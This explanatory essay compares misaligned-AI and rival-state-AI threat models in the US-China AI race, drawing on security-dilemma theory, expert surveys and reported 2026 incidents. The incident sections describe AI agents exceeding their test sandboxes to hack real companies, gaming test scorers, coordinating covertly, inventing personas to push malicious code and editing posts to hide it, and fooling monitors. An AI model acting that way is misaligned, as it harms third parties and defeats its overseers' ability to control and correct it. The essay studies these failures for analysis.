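# Misaligned AI or a Rival State's AI: Two Threat Models in International AI Competition

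## What are the two threat models?

States competing over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) fear two different things. The first is misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In the worst case, this leads to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system. The second is rival-state AI, a system that does what a hostile government wants and that the government uses against other states.

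An AI agent could do the same damage because it is misaligned or because a rival state ordered it to. For example, an agent might break into an electricity company's control network and open the circuit breakers at a dozen substations, blacking out a city. In the first threat model, nobody ordered the attack. A software firm had told the agent to probe the firm's own defences, but the agent strayed outside them and broke into the grid because access happened to help it pursue the task. The firm is as alarmed as the city's residents and would stop the agent if it could. In the second threat model, officers of a rival government ordered the attack. They can call the agent off and may have demands, so threats and bargaining might work on them. Threats and bargaining would do little in the first case, because the agent's owner never wanted the attack.

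A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, with what aims and abilities, and by what path. Filled in for the two cases, it looks like this:

| | Misaligned system | Rival-state AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An AI system acting against the wishes of its own developers and users | A hostile government, with an AI system as its instrument |
| Aims | Goals that emerged from training by accident; no ill will towards people required | The government's own: safety, power, leverage over other states |
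| Capability | Enough to evade or resist the people in charge of it | Enough to beat other states' defences while still obeying orders |
| Path to harm | Developers run the system, it pursues its goals, and people fail to stop it | The government gains an edge in AI and uses it to attack, spy or coerce |

The two threat models differ most over control. A misaligned system is dangerous because its operators cannot control it, while a rival state's AI is dangerous because a hostile government can use it as intended. A method that made AI systems reliably obedient would reduce the danger from misalignment but give a hostile government a better weapon.

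Both threats can also arise in the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers in a US-Chinese race to build the most powerful AI: a rival may get ahead, the race may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. Fear alone could start the war, before any AI system had harmed anyone. A hostile government might also lose control of its own system, and the threat would then be misaligned AI rather than a rival state's AI.

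### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it using deep learning instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a very large mathematical function, whose adjustable numbers are called weights, and have it predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and a procedure adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned a high score.

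Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model, including someone who stole it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

A model on its own turns an input into an output. An AI agent is a model that works in a loop with software tools. It receives a goal, picks an action such as running a command, reads the result and picks the next action, for hours if necessary. An agent can therefore carry out an intrusion into a power company's network that a chatbot could only describe.

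Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intended. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways in which training can fail to do this. First, training rewards a score that only approximates what the trainers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Second, many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, so a system may act quite differently when deployed in unfamiliar conditions. Testing catches some of these failures, but frontier systems can frequently detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

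Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most mental work at least as well as skilled people. Rendall and colleagues use a slightly stricter standard, the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. (Since September 2026, the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI.) In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have quickly moved earlier since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it already exists.

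AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, with each generation helping to build a better one. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. It could give a state that is only a few months ahead a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

### A rival that is aggressive and a rival that is afraid

The rival-state AI threat model assumes a hostile government, and hostility is hard to judge from outside. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this difficulty. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Private citizens seldom face this problem because they can protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. Before 1914, however, Britain needed a navy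 strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also cut off any other country's trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British believed it was aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but that they overlooked how long German colonies and trade had been vulnerable to the British navy.

Jervis explains the logic with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal and ruins the hunt for everyone else. Each hunter therefore ranks the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: sharing the stag, catching a rabbit while the others wait, everyone catching rabbits, and waiting while someone else leaves. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter will chase a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, the top two outcomes are reversed,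 so each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates.

A state that arms only out of fear has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt. It would rather all states showed restraint, but it arms because it doubts the others will, and good evidence of their restraint could persuade it to stop. An aggressive state would arm despite such evidence because it stands to gain from the others' restraint, but other states find the two kinds hard to tell apart.

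How strongly fear drives a state to act depends on how bad it would be to wait while a rival moves ahead. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. In much of the present argument about AI, the two sides likewise disagree less about the other country's character than about how bad it would be to come second.

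Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen near the Persian-Afghan border if only Britain built a railway there, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building but, as Jervis points out, left out the possibility that neither would build.

Governments sometimes mistake a frightened state for an aggressive one, or the reverse. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the alliance. A government that thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious will take every protest as evidence of aggressive plans, and will arm further. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later review of Jervis's article, uses his term "spiral model" for the result, in which states that want only security drive one another into competition.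 Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Its leaders took Hitler for an insecure man with limited grievances, and followed a policy that would have suited a contented Germany. The difference matters in practice because reassurance calms a frightened state but encourages an aggressive one.

Whether a state's motive is defensive does not always matter to its neighbours, though. French leaders in 1799 sought no new conquests, but they still attacked other countries because they believed that only an offensive could protect what the Revolution had already won.

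Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive AI are hard to tell apart because an agent that finds software flaws can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong. Whether AI makes attack easier than defence is still disputed.

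### Accidents, misuse and structure

Much of the confusion about AI risk comes from looking only for someone to blame. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts had settled into two categories of risk. Accident risks come from systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. Misaligned AI is an accident risk. A rival state's AI is a misuse risk, at least from its targets' point of view, though the rival government would probably call it defence.

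Competition between states fits neither category, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third, structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's situation and incentives. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off. Their test is to imagine one person or organisation behaving better. The risk is one of accident or misuse if a more careful engineer or stopping a criminal would have prevented most of the harm, and structural if the danger would have stayed about the same.

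Their historical example is the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and one prominent reading is that this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the timetables mattered, so the example works better as an illustration than as evidence.

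In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Competition between companies and office politics had led to what looked like a technical accident.

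Legislatures and courts can change such incentives for every company in a country at once, but no authority can do the same for states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and their "machine speed" put American forces at a disadvantage. Work knew the risk of accidents, but concern about what adversaries would choose could override it.

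An AI race is a risk of this kind. Each side speeds up development because it fears the other will get there first, and replacing one reckless executive or belligerent minister would not remove that fear. A race may also increase both of the other kinds of risk, by shortening the time for safety work and by giving each government a reason to use its AI against the other. Researchers use formal models of races to estimate how strong the effect on safety is.

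### Where the two models came from

The worry about misaligned systems developed among computer scientists and philosophers writing about machines smarter than people. Rendall and colleagues cite Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) for one of its central ideas, that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and keep itself running. David Chalmers published a philosophical analysis of the intelligence explosion in 2010. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covers these themes at length and is still the usual overview.

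Scholars in strategic studies took up AI a little later and asked different questions, about how it would affect the speed of war, nuclear command and the ranking of the great powers. Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne wrote on strategy in the age of AI in 2016, and Michael Horowitz on AI and the balance of power in 2018. This work mostly concerned "narrow" AI, systems confined to one domain, and Rendall and colleagues complain that students of international relations have mostly kept to it. Still, the two literatures overlapped. Bostrom had already considered what a state might do if it reached superintelligence first, and Rendall and colleagues draw on Ayoub and Payne to suggest that people and an advanced AI could end up in a security dilemma with each other.

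### Who leads at the end of 2026

American companies lead, and most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind. Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and placed it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could in future be up to nine months behind, partly because of American export controls.

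Other measures make the gap look much smaller. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as closing "almost completely", and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. These figures can be consistent with the estimates in months, because when all the leading models score near the top of a test, systems half a year apart can differ by only a few points.

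The answer also depends on the skill being measured. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of the comparison site Arena, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). For an attack on a power grid, the hacking result is the relevant one.

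*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American companies at the frontier against dozens of strong Chinese developers, a group whose members keep changing. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that this was not the only explanation for their progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, a LessWrong post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), separates what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it obtains through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Tilmanr and Schaeffer care more about how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which cannot be measured by counting months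 while both sides are running at full speed.

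## What would make a misaligned system the main danger?

A system that nobody controls threatens every country, whichever one built it, so the size of the American lead matters less here than it does for a rival state's AI. The case for treating misaligned AI as the main danger has five premises:

1. AI systems become able to act over long periods better than people can.
2. Training leaves some of these systems with goals that nobody intended.
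3. Gaining power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so the systems try to do both.
4. Developers fail to notice or correct this in time.
5. The harm that follows is global.

All five premises have to hold, so modest doubts add up quickly. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 percent. Joseph Carlsmith used this kind of arithmetic on a similar six-step argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each step a probability between 40 and 95 percent, which produced an overall estimate of about 5 percent by 2070, and he later raised that estimate to more than 10 percent. Almost any story looks unlikely when split into enough steps, and some routes to disaster might skip a step. The exercise is most useful for finding where people disagree.

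### The incidents of 2026

Before 2026, evidence about misaligned systems came mostly from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. Then, during hacking tests, agents from several developers attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to target.

The largest incident took place at OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a target program to retrieve a piece of secret data. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for others on an internal server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents using this message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and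 datasets. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

The agents were trying to cheat at the test. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaw, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for it. Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and an agent could have passed by handing in the calculated flag.

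OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, stealing the answers. The two motives overlapped. An automated classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted this in its reasoning, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

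Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. In each case the prompt said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. In the fourth case, which dated from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

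In July Anthropic said that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, but by September it no longer accepted this as a full explanation. Its researchers had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the earlier context, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and had been reckless about the harm. They found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

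Agents did cooperate and conceal their behaviour in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind.

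UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent had escaped, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

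Meta and Google have confirmed incidents of their own. CNN described Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has also evaded controls. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says it got past a British AISI testing sandbox in August, while *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) credits the finding to the American company Frontier Security. Investigators have published much less about these three cases, so they are mainly evidence that the problem extends beyond one developer or country. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

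### Can AI systems outdo people over long periods?

These attacks took sustained and skilled work. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and many of OpenAI's agents worked for several days. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws. They also organised themselves, and within five days of the first message they had set up personal mailboxes, rules about who could change shared files, and digital signatures to prevent impersonation. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

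Hacking suits AI agents unusually well, though, because an attempt either works or fails and the agent finds out at once. Running a company or a military campaign gives slower and more ambiguous feedback. Agents did less well at investigating the attack. Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, to analyse about 1,300 records of agents' work. These agents made errors and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but people alone could not have done the work in the six days available. On this evidence, AI systems already work faster and at larger scale than people, but their judgement is still worse.

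### Does training produce unintended goals?

OpenAI's training records show how unintended behaviour can develop. In one task, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. Over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also became much more frequent.

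OpenAI says this kind of cheating is common to all current frontier models. Most of it is fairly mild, such as finding answers on public websites or in a software project's version history. The company has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has observed, but some still work. Even a cheating rate of 1 percent would mean about 100 cases in 10,000 runs, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests.

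A model that habitually cheats when a task gets hard may have no goal that lasts beyond the task. Alignment training also had some effect on the agents in these incidents. When one of OpenAI's agents proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent complied. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

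Newer models also seem to behave better. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two later models. It is uncertain how much of this improvement would carry over to the real world, because the later models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI on this point. The improvement may come from better training or from newer models noticing when they are in a test.

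### Why would a system seek power?

A system with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of selling shoes would both benefit from more money, computing power and access to machines, and neither could pursue its goal after being shut down. Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

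Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified version, a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leaves nine others within reach. If its goal gives each of the ten outcomes a random value, shutdown is best only a tenth of the time. With *n* outcomes open to a running system, the chance is 1/(*n* + 1), so fewer goals favour shutdown as a system becomes able to do more.

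However, developers do not choose goals at random. They reward models for following instructions and for stopping when a person tells them to, so training may well produce one of the rare goals that favour accepting shutdown. The mathematics also describes a system that always chooses perfectly among all its options, and real models do not. Finally, a goal can have a time limit, and an agent that cares only about finishing today's task has no use for power next year.

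In the Hugging Face attack, agents tried to gain power but showed little interest in their own survival. Of the 100 agents in the automated classification, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. Some wanted general capabilities because these might be useful to the other agents. Yet some agents deliberately risked ending their own runs to gather information for the group. A coordinator told one volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer accepted. Many of these volunteers believed they had already failed their own tasks and so had little to lose, but an agent that valued survival for its own sake would have refused.

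The investigators found reckless pursuit of an assigned task, which is different from a lasting drive for power but could still be enough to cause a disaster. An agent has reason to seek access for as long as its task requires, and developers are trying to build agents that can handle longer tasks. A project can also outlast the agents that began it, as happened with OpenAI's message board, where no agent needed a goal beyond the test. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a successor with a much larger computing budget, and the successor handed out hundreds of assignments. After the attack, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted some of its methods.

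Stopping the agents did work, though. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, apparently because some outside process had ended their runs, and the attack faded.

### Would developers notice in time?

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents crashed the internal server, and engineers found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. The engineers made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared. OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

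Other organisations also detected problems late. Anthropic discovered its January incident only in August, and its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this serious. UK AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unsanctioned activity had by then gone on for up to three days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards.

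Developers can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but monitors can miss misbehavior. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims to be in a simulation persuaded them too. Developers also can't count on agents to report one another. An automated search of the records from the Hugging Face attack found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

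Still, people did find out, and the remedies were mostly ordinary. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products can reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company made these estimates itself, knowing what to look for. The agents were also fairly easy to catch because they rarely tried to hide from people, though they worked hard to fool automated checks. A system that set out to deceive its developers would be much harder to detect, and competition may leave developers less time to look for signs of deception.

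### Would the harm be global?

None of the incidents came close to global harm. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The argument that a break-in at one company could lead to a threat to everyone therefore rests mostly on theory. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems could become more capable than people and, by copying themselves, far outnumber them. A state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped human control might take that place instead.

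Many versions of this story depend on an intelligence explosion. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues rank among the strongest sceptical pieces, argues against expecting one. Thorstad thinks such a dramatic claim needs very strong evidence and that its supporters have not supplied it. Good ideas usually become harder to find. By one estimate, keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One slow step, such as building hardware, can hold up all the others. Exponential growth in computing power has also often produced only linear gains in performance.

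AI progress will speed up if AI adds to the research effort faster than research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the effort going into AI research. If the next doubling needs three times as much work as the last, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down. If it needs only one and a half times as much, it will take three-quarters as long, and the one after that will be faster still. Nobody knows the true ratio. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a feedback loop may already be visible, given how much AI companies now rely on AI agents for engineering.

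Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI would be this dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They also distinguish capability from power, which depends on what people and institutions allow a system to do. They argue that companies will not give an AI system important work until it has proved reliable at lesser work, so a system that pursued its goals too literally, with disastrous results, would fail long before anyone put it in charge of something vital. On this view, safety depends more on controls around the model, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, than on perfecting the model itself.

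The incidents support this advice about controls. Anthropic believes its own would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. But the argument about gradual trust does not cover what happened at OpenAI. Nobody had trusted the agents with Hugging Face's systems, and they broke in anyway. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so customers' caution could not restrain it. OpenAI also knew about monitoring and limited permissions but still left gaps.

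Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that companies learn from such failures, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do, and that breaking into a company falls far short of taking over a country. That answer depends largely on whether failures stay small enough to learn from. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

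### What do experts expect?

The expert survey behind the 2047 forecast mentioned earlier also asked about catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues ran it in October 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68 percent still thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly.

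The answers varied greatly with the wording. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. When the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10 percent, although a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a disaster with any cause. Respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that it would automate all occupations by 2116, 69 years later. The survey shows that concern was widespread among researchers in 2023, but its exact percentages deserve little weight. The survey also predates all the incidents described here.

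Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gave a higher figure the same year, putting the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent in *My Views on "Doom"* (2023). A takeover would require repeated failures of ordinary security and systems much more capable than those in the 2026 incidents.

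## What would make a rival state's AI the main danger?

The case for treating a rival state's AI as the main danger also has five premises:

1. A rival government wants to harm other states, or would coerce them if it could.
2. It can obtain AI at or near the frontier.
3. Its AI systems do what it wants.
4. A lead in AI turns into military or political power.
5. Other states cannot offset that power in time.

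The premise about obedience holds only if alignment largely works, at least in the rival's systems. Someone who expects developers to lose control of superintelligence should doubt that any government could use it to rule the world. Both threats could still be real at different times, because a government might win a war with systems it controls and lose control of more capable ones a few years later. Obedience doesn't have to be perfect, since spies can use a system that gets one answer in ten wrong if they check its work.

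The government also needs the people who build the systems to cooperate. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the US military barred Anthropic from working for it after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The military then recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace Anthropic, so one company's refusal did not stop it for long.

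All five premises can apply to any major power. To officials in Beijing or Tehran, the rival state's AI is American, and all three cases below involve American systems.

### Intentions and access

American statements give Chinese officials some reason to worry. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority. China's government has aimed since 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That is an ambition to lead an industry, and Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

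A government's present intentions are an uncertain guide to its future behaviour, though. A government that wants only security today might start to coerce its neighbours once AI made coercion easy, and its rivals have to plan years ahead.

It is easier to judge whether a rival can reach the frontier. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, which is close enough for many military and intelligence uses. A state can also use its rival's models.

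### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes them all to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but does not give the evidence for this.

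The hackers chose the targets. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own, and gave them to many copies of Claude. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to help with such attacks, so the hackers pretended to be employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value.

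People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

AI gave the hackers more labour and speed. They relied mostly on freely available tools that any competent intruder would know, but Claude could use them on many targets at once, at several requests per second. Claude was also unreliable. Its output included passwords that did not work and public information labelled as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

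The campaign shows that a state can attack with a frontier model without having one of its own. But the hackers had to deceive the American model they used, and it ran on a service that Anthropic could monitor. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them and warned the victims. A government running its own model, or an open-weight one, on its own computers would avoid both problems.

States have also long spied on one another and usually tolerate it. The campaign is good evidence that governments will use AI against other countries, but weaker evidence that AI will let one country dominate another.

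### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than earlier ones. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic initially restricted the model to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software under Project Glasswing.

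Hacking into a system this way requires finding a flaw and then writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed these two skills separately. For exploit writing, it combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

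The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered, both of which save experts' time.

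*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had succeeded. Quinn noted on the technology site Digit that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

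The rival-state argument depends a great deal on who gets such a model first. A hostile government with a seven-month lead in writing exploits could break into many systems before defenders knew what they faced. In this case an American company, Anthropic, had the model first and used the head start to fix software flaws. The fixes protect anyone who installs them, including people in China. But Anthropic also decided who could use the model, while the rest of the world ran software with flaws that only a few organisations knew about. Chinese officials have warned about American models for similar reasons.

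### Maven in the Iran war

The United States used AI in war on a large scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to Klare, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask for a particular kind of target, such as missile batteries, and receive a ranked list. Maven also suggests which unit and weapon to use, and after a strike it can review the damage and produce a new list. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems to do this.

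AI increased the speed and number of attacks. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, and the US military had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days. Sources disagree about how much language models contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents.

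The strikes did not win the war. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had hit most of the targets on their list. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tanker crews dared to pass through the Strait of Hormuz (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for military victory.

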